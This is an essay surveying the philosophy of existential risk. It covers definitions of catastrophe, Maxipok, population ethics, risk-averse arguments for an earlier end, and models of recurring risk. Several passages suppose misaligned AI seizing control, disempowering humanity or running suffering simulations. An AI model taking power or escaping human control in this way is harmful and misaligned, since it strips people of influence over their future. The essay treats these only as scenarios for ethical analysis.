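# Survival or a good ending: what existential-risk work should aim at

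## What survival and a good ending mean

An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of some other loss from which humanity would never recover. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are standard examples. Most people who work on these threats try to make survival more likely. A smaller number prepare in case those efforts fail, looking for ways to limit the resulting suffering, leave something good behind after humanity, or care for people through a collapse.

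These aims compete for the same people and money. Suppose a small research group puts humanity's chance of surviving the arrival of very powerful AI at 5% and can take on one more project. One proposal might raise that chance slightly. Another would not change it, but would make an AI system that seizes control less likely to cause vast suffering. A third would help people live decently in the years that remain. Everyone in the group accepts the 5% estimate, so the choice depends on what else they value, and they can hardly state their disagreement until they agree on what "survival" and "a good ending" mean.

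### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction means the end of the human species with no human descendants left. Existential catastrophe is broader. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted such outcomes into four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life goes on but can never develop into a more advanced, posthuman form. In a "shriek", a posthuman civilisation realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation drifts gradually and irrevocably until the things we value have all but vanished.

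In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. Extinction is the most obvious way to destroy it, but Ord also includes an unrecoverable worldwide collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. A new dark age, however terrible, does not count if people eventually recover from it. From here on, "survival" means avoiding every existential catastrophe, which requires more than humans continuing to exist.

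In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why extinction, though the simpler notion, picks out the wrong events. Humanity will die out at some point, if only in the heat death of the universe, so only dying out early can be the bad thing. And the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be bad from an impartial point of view if the species or machines that take over share what makes humans special, which for Greaves is intelligence and a high degree of sentience, the capacity to feel. Her best version of an extinction definition is therefore the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Even this definition leaves out too much. A nuclear war might leave a remnant that lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds, a totalitarian regime might hold the whole world permanently, or extreme climate change might reduce the number of people the Earth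 can support without bringing extinction any closer.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, tested the definitions on two hypothetical totalitarian regimes. The first is inescapable and lasts thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. An extinction definition places the catastrophe at the eruption, though most of the damage came when the regime took power. Bostrom's definition, which requires a permanent loss, correctly places it at the takeover. The second regime leaves a slight chance of escape. Its takeover still seems to be a catastrophe, but if people do escape, the loss was not permanent and Bostrom's definition excludes it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose to count any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. On that test the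 takeover is a catastrophe even if people later escape.

An escape would then be the opposite kind of event. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an "existential eucatastrophe", an event after which expected value is much higher than before, and they call the chance of such an event "existential hope". The origin of life may have been an existential eucatastrophe. Tolkien coined the word "eucatastrophe" for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale.

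Greaves accepts the appeal to expected value and makes it exact. Write EV for the expected value of the future on present evidence, EV(C) for its expected value if event C happens, and EV(X) for its value if humanity goes immediately but painlessly extinct. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

EV − EV(C) > α · (EV − EV(X)),

where α is some large fraction; Greaves suggests 90% but would also accept 50%. She adds that the loss should be permanent, which keeps out a freak case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people and the world then returns to normal.

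Greaves distinguishes causing a catastrophe from revealing one. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI technology has made permanent, a fact known only to its inner circle. When the public finds out years later, everyone's expectations collapse, but intuitively the catastrophe was the takeover. To get this result, Greaves asks what an event C would bring about, holding earlier causes fixed, and ignores what C would merely reveal. (The technical name is counterfactual imaging, as opposed to conditioning.) By the same reasoning, if a group cuts its estimate of survival from 20% to 5% after reading bad news, it has learned about a danger, but nothing has yet been lost.

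None of these definitions is neutral about values. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object that Bostrom's version treats a failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. It would therefore put a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress in the same category as one that died in a nuclear war. Many people would find that absurd. The objection is to Bostrom's account of what potential consists in, but a definition by expected value has a similar problem, since somebody still has to say which futures are valuable. Greaves concedes that her formula, which measures events against extinction, picks out very bad events only if early extinction is itself very bad, which some views in population ethics deny.

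### Maxipok and the value of failure

Bostrom used the concept to propose a rule of thumb called Maxipok. As Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) restates it, someone pursuing the impartial good should try to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

A short formula shows what the rule leaves out. Let p be the chance of survival, S the average value of the futures in which humanity survives, and F the average value of those in which it does not. Then

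EV = p·S + (1 − p)·F.

Zero on this scale is immediate, painless extinction with nothing of value afterwards. Suppose the research group sets S at 100. If p is 0.05 and F is 0, the expected value of the future is 5. If failures tend to bring great suffering, so that F is −20, the expected value is 5 − 19, or −14. If they tend to leave something good behind and F is 10, it is 14.5. The chance of survival is the same in all three cases, so they rank equally under Maxipok, which is based only on p.

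Some writers replace p with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2 they are measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the odds. A 5% chance is about −4.2 bits.

Most writing on existential risk sets F near zero, and often does so without comment. The research group Forethought does it in the open. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) begins with both terms of the formula and then drops the failure term, because it first defines failure as a future of exactly zero value. It goes on to admit that a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended, is very unlikely to be worth literally nothing. So it redefines failure as any event that all but guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where the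 best feasible future counts as 100%. (Forethought's letters differ from the ones here. Its S is the probability of survival, and its F stands for Flourishing, the value of the future if humanity survives.)

That approximation is safe at the odds of survival Forethought has in mind. If survival is 80% likely and the average surviving future is worth a tenth of the best feasible one, the success term is 8 and the failure term is at most 0.02. If survival is only 5% likely, the success term falls to 0.5 and the failure term can reach 0.095, nearly a fifth as much. The approximation also doesn't cover failures whose value is far from zero, whether positive or negative. Under Forethought's wording, a permanent hell counts as survival with terrible Flourishing, because its value is far from zero. In the formula above, it belongs in F as a negative value.

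Maxipok requires not only a low F but also that people can do little to change F or S. The underlying view, which *Beyond Existential Risk* calls Dichotomy, is that possible futures fall into two clusters, one near zero in value and one very good, and that no action can move an outcome outside them. Forethought rejects this view, mainly because it thinks people can improve the futures in which humanity survives. People who plan for a good ending object to Maxipok on different grounds, denying either that F is fixed or that only outcomes matter.

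### Four things people call a good ending

In one use of the phrase, a good ending is a flourishing future that follows survival. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) separates Surviving from Flourishing in this way and counts permanent disempowerment, along with extinction, as a failure to survive. The aim is to raise S, which makes most sense to people who are fairly hopeful about p. In the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, William MacAskill, the philosopher behind the series, says that on his own numbers the argument holds only if the risk of catastrophe this century is below 90%, and that it gets much weaker as the risk rises. The group at 5% survival is already above that threshold.

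The other three uses suppose that survival fails. The most modest is a less harmful failure. Work toward it consists of fail-safe measures, which make the result of a failure less bad without preventing it. The worst outcomes this work tries to avoid are s-risks, risks of suffering in cosmically significant amounts. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* sets out how these relate to existential risks. If an AI system killed everyone and then ran huge numbers of detailed simulations with suffering beings inside them, that would be both an existential and a suffering catastrophe. But a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness would be a suffering catastrophe that might, on some moral views, still fulfil humanity's potential. Forethought remarks in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* that almost nobody has even a latent interest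 in making misaligned AI produce a somewhat better future if it kills us all.

A good ending can also mean that humanity has a good successor, a non-human or post-human form of life or mind whose existence is a good thing. Whether such successors have value is a separate dispute, but if they do, they raise F, perhaps by a great deal.

Finally, a good ending can mean that people live humanity's last period well, looking after one another and keeping their commitments as society breaks down. This hardly affects F. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* splits expected value into a near-term part, up to 2100, and a future part. It argues that anyone who accepts longtermism, which gives the far future most of the weight, must choose an action that is near-best for the future part. The last decades of humanity would fall in the near-term part. Someone who cares about them can reject that weighting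 or appeal to duties to people now alive. *Introducing Better Futures* allows that such duties matter in addition to long-run consequences.

### Three cases

| Case | Has humanity survived? | Extinction of *Homo sapiens* | Loss of potential (Ord) | Loss of expected value (Greaves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes control and leaves humans a small protected territory | No, though humans exist | No catastrophe | Catastrophe | Depends on what the AI does elsewhere, and on the odds beforehand |
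| Humans die out and contented artificial minds replace them | No, unless the minds count as human descendants | Catastrophe | Depends on whether the minds are moral agents | No catastrophe if enough of them live well |
| The last generation grows old in peace | No | Not until the last person dies | Catastrophe once nobody can reverse it | Catastrophe if the lives that never begin count as a loss |

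*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case almost identical to the protected territory: a misaligned AI takes power, creates a future of near-zero value, and conserves humans as we have conserved giant pandas. Forethought counts this as an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) puts it in a separate category, permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses all meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and any realistic way to regain it, though people may live in material comfort.

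Greaves's formula gives less stable results, because they depend on how likely survival seemed beforehand. Suppose the territory, and whatever the AI builds around it, are worth 10 on the scale where survival is worth 100. For someone who began at 80% survival, expected value falls from 82 to 10, a loss of 88%, which is a catastrophe on the 50% threshold. For the group at 5%, it falls from 14.5 to 10, a loss of 31%, which is not a catastrophe on either threshold. Greaves herself notes that once a bad outcome is nearly certain, its arrival changes little, though escaping it would be a eucatastrophe. But it would be odd for the same event to count as less severe because people were pessimistic beforehand. Measuring the loss from before the danger arose avoids this problem, much as Greaves suggests judging past catastrophes by the evidence people had before they happened.

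Whether a future of contented artificial minds counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how the term is defined. Ord uses "humanity" to mean more than our species. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes him as including any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. The artificial minds would therefore have to respond to moral reasons, which a mind can fail to do and still be contented. Greaves requires only large numbers of beings with high welfare, even if a non-sentient AI created them. Both would call it a catastrophe if the minds only appeared contented and felt nothing. Ord lists replacement by machines incapable of feeling among his examples of a dystopia that people might choose by mistake.

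Counting non-human successors as survival or as failure doesn't change the expected value, but it does change what Maxipok recommends. Suppose there is a 5% chance of human survival worth 100, a 10% chance of contented successors worth 60, and an 85% chance of an outcome worth nothing. The expected value is 11. If the successors count as failure, p is 5%, F is about 6.3, and a project that moves two percentage points of probability from the worthless outcome to the successors has no value under Maxipok. If they count as survival, p is 15%, and the same project has as much value under Maxipok as one that adds two points to the chance of human survival. In fact it raises the expected value by 1.2, while the human version raises it by 2. It is clearer to count replacement by non-human minds as a failure of survival and to include whatever value they have in F.

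**The last generation.** Suppose that everyone alive becomes infertile, nobody finds a cure, and people live out their lives without war or want. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the loss of the ability to reproduce from completed extinction. Concluding that the first will lead to the second requires explicit assumptions about biology and technology, since a cure might still be found. If no cure is possible, the catastrophe happened when fertility was lost. The death of the last person decades later takes away very little more, just as the supervolcano did under the inescapable regime.

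How bad this is depends on population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes that differ in who exists. On the total view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, the loss is immense. Greaves observes that the answer is less clear on person-affecting views, where how bad an outcome is depends on how bad it is for somebody, and that early extinction may not be bad at all on views that give strong priority to reducing suffering. In the formula, F for this case is a little above zero. If the last generation spent its final decades in violence and hunger, the score would be only slightly lower, compared with the value of a future millions of years long. Anyone who thinks the difference between these two endings matters a great deal has to weigh it by something other than the long-run total.

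## The case for survival, and what a high risk does to it

How the last generation lives hardly affects the long-run total, yet that total is the main reason for thinking survival so important. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people would agree that each is worse than the one before. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% far worse than the step from peace to 99%, because only the 99% war would leave survivors who could rebuild.

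Pettigrew (2022) puts numbers on the comparison in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, assuming that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports 10 billion people throughout. With peace, there would be 10 billion billion years of human life. If 1% of people survive the war and the population recovers within a thousand years, humanity would lose just under 8,000 billion of those years. If nobody survives, it would lose more than 9 billion billion further years, over a million times as many.

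Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that very advanced technology could sustain a huge population of happy people across the accessible part of the universe, so every year of delay in getting there forgoes an enormous number of good lives. He concluded that standard utilitarians should nevertheless maximise safety rather than speed, where safety means the probability that space colonisation eventually happens. If the good future lasts a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it. One extra percentage point of risk loses a hundredth of it on average, as much as a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delay, but later writers usually mean the loss from extinction, according to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*.

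The argument for making survival the aim has three premises:

1. If humanity survives, the future could hold very great value.
2. Failure forfeits nearly all of that value.
3. People alive now can change the odds.

In the formula EV = p·S + (1 − p)·F, raising the chance of survival by Δp gains Δp·(S − F). In these terms, the premises are that S is huge, F is small by comparison, and Δp is above zero. If S is large enough, even a tiny Δp produces a large expected gain. Pettigrew imagines a donation to a malaria charity with a 90% chance of saving ten children, who would each live another 70 years. The expected benefit is 630 years of life. Giving the same money to a fund that works to prevent extinction might lower the chance of extinction by one in a million billion. On Parfit's assumptions, that reduction is worth about 9,000 years of life.

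### Reasons that many moral views share

The case for survival can be made without counting years of life. The essay *Existential risk as common cause* (2018) begins with someone who believes that art alone makes life worth living. They might fund artists or lobby for arts budgets. But the end of life would destroy all art and prevent any more, so they also have a reason to reduce existential risk. The same reasoning works for friendship, knowledge, justice, religion and most other things people value for their own sake.

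A reason to want survival becomes a reason to put it first only if the threat is fairly likely, fairly soon, and preventable, as the essay acknowledges. It also requires promoting values rather than just honouring them, a distinction the essay takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Someone who honours honesty tells the truth, while someone who promotes it tries to bring about as much honesty as possible, now and later, so only the promoter has to worry about the honesty that extinction would prevent. People who put their own family or community first can also reject the argument. So can egoists, though Samuel Scheffler argues that even our own projects need a future with other people in it.

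A reader of the essay pointed out that the same argument can be made against survival. The end of life would end all cruelty, injustice and pain, so anyone who cares most about preventing those has a reason to welcome it. Most people care about both the goods and the evils, and for them the case for survival depends on whether the future would contain more good or more evil.

### Would a long future be good?

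Parfit's own answer was tentative. In a later book he wrote that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good". Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, remarks that "might" falls far short of "will". Mogensen examines what each of the main theories of population ethics implies about human survival, by which he means only that humans do not go extinct.

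The total view seems to favour survival most plainly, since every good life adds to the sum, but the sum also includes animals. American farms produced nearly 9 billion broiler chickens in 2007, and if those birds' lives are worse than no life at all, a long human future with farms like these would add a vast amount of suffering. Human activity has also shrunk wild animal populations, with land vertebrate species declining by an average of 28% over forty years. Whether that is a loss or a gain depends on whether wild animals mostly have good lives or hunger, disease and predation make their lives mostly bad. Critical-level views count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some positive threshold. Most wild animals probably fall below any threshold high enough for philosophers' purposes, and so may some people. On such a view, the destruction of wildlife would hardly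 count against humanity, a result that Mogensen calls astonishing.

Another common view, which philosophers call the procreation asymmetry, holds that adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. Mogensen thinks it is a mistake to treat this as an argument for extinction on the grounds that any future will contain some miserable lives and the happy ones cannot make up for them. Suppose one person exists with welfare 5. According to the asymmetry, adding a second person with welfare 1 does not make things worse. Now suppose both have 4 instead. That is an improvement, since the total is higher and the two are equally well off. So two people at 4 cannot be worse than one person at 5, even though the original person has lost something and the only other change was the neutral addition of a happy life. The neutral addition has cancelled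 a harm, and happy future lives might cancel the badness of miserable ones in the same way.

Neutral additions can cancel benefits too. Suppose one person rises from 5 to 6 and a second person is added at 1. The first person has gained, but two people at 5 each would be better than two at 6 and 1, and the asymmetry implies that two people at 5 are no better than one. The change is therefore no improvement overall. So someone who accepts the asymmetry can deny that extinction is desirable and still have trouble showing that survival is.

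Views that put human achievement above welfare give mixed support for survival. If the average level of achievement matters most, a long and comfortable future could lower it, just as a great film director's reputation might be higher if he had retired early. A conservative might say that humanity is precious and deserves preservation for its own sake, as a cathedral does. Mogensen replies that humans are also capable of profound evil, and that we threaten other species much as people fear AI will threaten us.

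Someone who is uncertain between these theories and averages across them will reach a lower estimate than someone who adopts the total view. Some plausible theories treat inequality as bad in itself and others treat it as neutral, but Mogensen knows of none that treats it as good. The critical level might be zero or positive, but no plausible theory of this kind makes it negative. A person can accept Parfit's arithmetic about how many people there might be and still doubt that S is large. But many of these doubts concern how people will treat animals and other minds, which people can change, so they are at least as much reasons to improve the future as reasons to give up on it.

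### A risk-averse case for an earlier end

Even someone who expects the future to be good on average may worry about how widely the possible outcomes vary. Pettigrew argues that longtermists who dislike risk should prefer humanity to die out sooner. He uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility. A chooser starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. Ordinary expected utility uses the probability itself as the weight, but Pettigrew raises it to the power 1.5, so a 50% chance gets a weight of about 35%. A birdwatcher with this attitude would be as happy with a guaranteed 35 or so new species as with an even chance of 100 or none.

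He then imagines two charities. The Happy Future Fund works for a long and happy future, and the Quiet End Foundation works for a painless end to humanity. A donation to either shifts the probabilities slightly, by multiples of ε (one in ten billion). He measures value in years of extremely happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability now | Happy Future Fund | Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
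| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3ε | −2ε |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | Nearly all the rest | +2ε | −2ε |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | −6ε | +6ε |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +ε | −2ε |

The Happy Future Fund slightly raises the chance of long misery, because the long future it helps secure may turn out to be miserable. It still has the highest expected value. Under risk weighting with a power of 1.5, however, the Quiet End Foundation comes first, doing nothing comes second, and the Happy Future Fund comes last. This weighting removes almost all the weight from a tiny chance of the best outcome, while giving a tiny chance of the worst outcome 1.5 times its usual weight. At these probabilities, a small change in the chance of long misery counts a thousand times as much as an equal change in the chance of long happiness.

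Pettigrew also argues that the conclusion applies even to people who don't mind risk. Suppose the leader of eight roped climbers must decide for all of them whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would accept the danger and three would not. He thinks she should turn back. If we should give extra weight to cautious people when a choice could seriously harm others, and if most people are cautious, then anyone choosing on humanity's behalf should choose as a risk-averse person would.

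He does not welcome this result, and he looks for a way to avoid it in the theory of value. For example, counting art and science as goods with no equally bad opposite would make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. He finds such repairs rather ad hoc. He also considers whether future people might be less averse to risk, and he defends Buchak's theory against the charge that it leads to irrational sequences of choices. He finds no step that clearly fails but remains "hopeful" that one does. Because the argument is so close in form to the longtermist one, he takes it to cast doubt on longtermist reasoning. He published a version of the paper in *The Monist* as *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024).

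The result depends heavily on the one-in-a-million chance of a long and happy future. With the other values and shifts unchanged, the Happy Future Fund beats doing nothing once that chance exceeds about 11%, and beats the Quiet End Foundation once it exceeds 36%. An optimist about survival might well put the chance above both thresholds. High risk makes Pettigrew's argument harder to reject, because a research group that puts survival at 5% would have to put the chance below both thresholds, even if it assumed that every surviving future would be long and happy.

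But the argument gives a risk-averse person no reason to prefer extinction to other ways of preventing misery. On the same numbers, a charity that lowered the chance of long misery by 2ε, without changing the chance of happy futures, would rank above the Quiet End Foundation. Mogensen adds that extinction is itself a gamble. Animals would remain, and if misaligned AI had caused the extinction, nobody could say what it would do afterwards.

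He also points out that nobody knows how much happiness or suffering exists elsewhere in the universe. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an immense amount of suffering, a 20% chance of an immense amount of happiness, and a 60% chance of neither. If the universe is full of suffering, the overall outcome is bad even if humanity's future is happy, and a risk-averse chooser gives a lot of weight to improving bad outcomes. With this uncertainty included, and slightly different probabilities from those in the table, Mogensen finds that survival ranks above extinction for powers as high as 21. Without it, extinction ranks higher at any power above about 1.38. This reply depends on large and speculative background quantities, but it shows how fragile the original ranking is.

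Mogensen argues that the principle of respecting other people's caution cannot straightforwardly cover future generations. The principle concerns how a gamble looks from each person's own point of view, and someone who will exist only if the gamble turns out a certain way has no defined level of welfare in the other cases.

### What failure leaves, and what anyone can do about it

The claim that failure forfeits nearly everything is easiest to defend for those who expect a very large future. Animals would outlive us, perhaps until the brightening Sun boils the oceans in one or two billion years, but their lives on one planet would amount to little compared with Bostrom's interstellar civilisation. A successor to humanity with powers comparable to that civilisation's would be a much larger exception to the claim.

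Michael Da Silva argues that, on most plausible consequentialist views, large enough benefits to people now alive could also make up for the potential welfare that extinction destroys. On Parfit's assumptions, those benefits would have to equal about 1.25 billion years of good life for each of 8 billion people. The trade becomes conceivable only if the future would have been short anyway. In *A good exit*, Handfield thinks the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations, and expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour an earlier end. That would be a hard problem for our distant descendants, but it gives us no reason to want extinction now.

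A more practical worry is whether anyone can change the odds. There are no past human extinctions to learn from, and *Existential risk as common cause* concedes that humanity has never carried out a century-long project with only one chance to succeed. The essay replies that uncertainty does not excuse inaction when so much is at stake. This reply helps only people who can tell whether their work raises or lowers the risk. As Pettigrew notes, virologists make viruses more dangerous in order to prepare vaccines and treatments, but an engineered virus could escape or be misused. Research on AI safety or nuclear safety could similarly give bad actors a blueprint. When S is enormous, even a tiny chance of doing harm matters a great deal, just as a tiny chance of helping does.

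### If the danger returns every century

So far S has been a fixed number. But humanity has to survive each century in turn, and someone who thinks this century very dangerous may have to think the same of later ones. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, builds on a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to show that taking these later risks into account makes a surprising difference.

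In the simplest version, every century that humanity survives is worth v, every century carries the same risk r, and every catastrophe is an extinction that leaves nothing of value. Humanity survives the present century with probability 1 − r, the present century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

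At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to 0.8v/0.2, or 4v, so the whole future is worth only four centuries of human life. At a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999 centuries.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century goes up by f·r. Surviving it wins the century itself, worth v, and then a future just like the one humanity faces today, worth v(1 − r)/r. Those add up to v/r. So the project gains

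f·r × v/r = f·v.

The risk cancels out, so halving it gains the same amount whether it is high or low. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5v, and halving a 0.1% risk adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 1,000v. Both gain 0.5v. When the risk is higher, halving it adds more to the chance of survival, but the future is worth proportionally less.

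The case for survival work looks worse for pessimists if we compare equal reductions in percentage points, which might seem fairer because halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one. A reduction of a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.005v when it is 20%. *Existential risk as common cause* originally made an exception for people who were almost certain that extinction would not happen. It later withdrew the exception, citing Ord, because if extinction is very unlikely, the future is probably very long and there is more to protect.

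Prevention still has value when risk is high. With 10 billion people alive at a time, v is a trillion years of human life, and cutting a 20% risk to 18% would be worth 100 billion years. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, argues against the stronger claim that the best available ways to reduce existential risk have astronomical value. On Parfit's assumptions, the donation that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million billion had an expected benefit of 9,000 years of life. At a constant risk of 20% per century, its expected benefit is about two days, compared with 630 years from the malaria charity.

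The gap comes from the assumption that humanity will last a billion years. To expect a future that long, one has to believe the risk per century will average about one in ten million. Ord puts the risk from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at one in 10,000 for the next century. If that were the only risk and it stayed constant, the expected future would be about a million years.

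Thorstad tries several more generous assumptions. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10% cut in this century's risk gains 0.5v at a risk of 20% and 50v at 0.2%. If value grows with the square of that number, the gains are 4.5v and almost 50,000v. Growth adds far more when risk is low because humanity is more likely to survive to benefit from it. At a risk of 20%, even a project that cut the risk in every century by 10% would gain only five-ninths of v, while a 90% cut in every century would gain 45v.

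### The time of perils

A pessimist can avoid this result by holding that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that technological civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they can destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control their powers, and that those that survive it become much safer. If humanity is in such a period, surviving this century could lead to an extremely long future.

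To test the idea, Thorstad supposes that a 20% risk per century lasts for a certain number of centuries and then falls to a low level for good. These are the gains from a 10% cut in the present century's risk:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

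(The text of *High risk, low reward* gives 160v for a later risk of 0.1%, but its table and formula give 16v.) The gain is very large only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. An analogy in the paper shows why length matters. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, with a long life ahead if they survive, should do almost anything to get through it. If the same daily risk lasted a whole year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and should spend the time as well as they could.

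Sagan and Ord hope that the risk will fall because humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds this hope too vague to support a drop this large. He considers greater unity between nations as one possible form of wisdom. A country with 5% of the world's population that began to act for everyone would have twenty times as many people to protect. That would be an improvement, but it is orders of magnitude short of what the pessimist needs.

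Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more precise argument from economic growth. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a rich society should spend more on safety and may drive the risk toward zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available but doubts that it applies to the risks pessimists fear. In Aschenbrenner's model, consumption causes the danger, whereas most pessimists blame new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one toward it. And the model assumes that society spends the ideal amount on safety, though each country would rather let others pay.

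Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these are only a tiny part of the existential risk. Ord estimates the total risk this century at one in six. Most of that comes from human activity, and an engineered pandemic or a misaligned AI system could probably reach a colony on Mars.

In a footnote, *High risk, low reward* sets aside the possibility that artificial intelligence might end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. For anyone whose pessimism is mainly about AI, this may be the possibility that matters most. The research group that puts survival at 5% implies a 95% risk. If all that danger falls in this century and the later risk is 0.1% per century, a 10% cut in the 95% risk is worth 95v. If another century just as dangerous follows, the same cut is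 worth less than 5v. So expecting more such centuries weakens the case for survival, but the group's low estimate for this century does not weaken it by itself.

The case for survival doesn't require confidence that the danger will pass. If someone gives just a 1% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%, that possibility alone adds about 1.6v to their expected gain, many times the 0.1v from a risk that stays at 20% forever. Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils would have to be very strong to make this possibility negligible. But the case then rests on a small chance of an enormous benefit, and Pettigrew's risk-averse chooser gives such chances little weight.

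### The paradox of doom

Extinction risk makes distant benefits count for less, even to someone who cares about the future as much as the present, because there may be nobody left to receive them. In economists' terms, it raises the discount rate, which is the rate at which benefits lose weight over time. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) examine this effect for people who care about themselves and their descendants, and conclude that the greater the threat, the weaker the incentive to prevent it.

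In their model, each person faces a constant yearly risk of dying, m, and humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction, M. A purely selfish person multiplies the weight of a benefit by (1 − M)(1 − m) for every year of waiting. The two risks have the same effect, since such a person loses the benefit either way. For someone who cares equally about their descendants, the yearly factor is 1 − M if the family stays the same size, because new births replace those who die. Having children hedges against individual death but not against extinction, which kills parents and children together. In an evolutionary version of the model, a child carries only half of a parent's genes, so the hedge is partial, but extinction risk still counts in full.

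For a family of constant size, a benefit 50 years away keeps 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, of its weight if the yearly extinction risk is 0.1%, and 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, if the risk is 2%. A selfish person who also faced a 1% yearly risk of dying would give the benefit 58% and 22% of its weight, respectively.

The argument that impatience leads to less prevention is weaker. M is fixed in the model, so nobody can spend anything to lower it. Growiec and Prettner argue outside the model that a more impatient society would be harder to persuade to invest in projects that reduce extinction risk. They concede that people might still approve a measure if they believed it would lower the risk. But preventive measures are meant to do that, so this exception covers most of the cases that matter.

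A small extension of the model shows when the step holds. If every year is equally good, a family of constant size values the future at 1/M years, which is 50 years at a risk of 2% and 1,000 years at 0.1%. Suppose a project would bring the yearly risk down to 0.1% permanently. Its value depends on the present risk and on how long the project takes:

| Yearly risk now | Gain if the risk falls at once | Gain if it falls after 50 years |
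|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500 years | 452 years |
| 0.5% | 800 years | 623 years |
| 2% | 950 years | 346 years |
| 5% | 980 years | 75 years |

If a project works at once, a higher present risk makes it more valuable, which is the opposite of the paradox. The discount rate is high only because of the danger that the project removes. If the project takes 50 years to work, its value rises with the risk at first, then collapses when the risk is so high that humanity will probably be extinct before the project takes effect. The paradox applies to slow prevention and to ordinary long-term investments that do nothing about extinction, such as a railway that takes decades to pay for itself. It also applies when a project can only cut the risk by a fixed proportion. Halving the yearly risk forever gains 1,000 years when the risk starts at 0.1% but only 50 when it starts at 2%, for the same reason as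 in Thorstad's model.

Growiec and Prettner offer their mechanism as one explanation of why humanity spends so little on preventing catastrophes. They also mention a simpler one, that people dismiss dangers that have not yet happened. Each country's reluctance to pay for everyone's safety would have the same effect. In their model, people respond to the risk they believe they face, whatever the true figure. A warning that raises this belief from 0.5% to 5% a year should make people keener on a fast remedy and much less keen on one that takes fifty years. Experiments would be needed to test whether real people respond this way.

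## "Dying with dignity" and counting progress in log-odds

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced online that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and that survival was unattainable. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke and finds that Yudkowsky's pessimism has not changed since.

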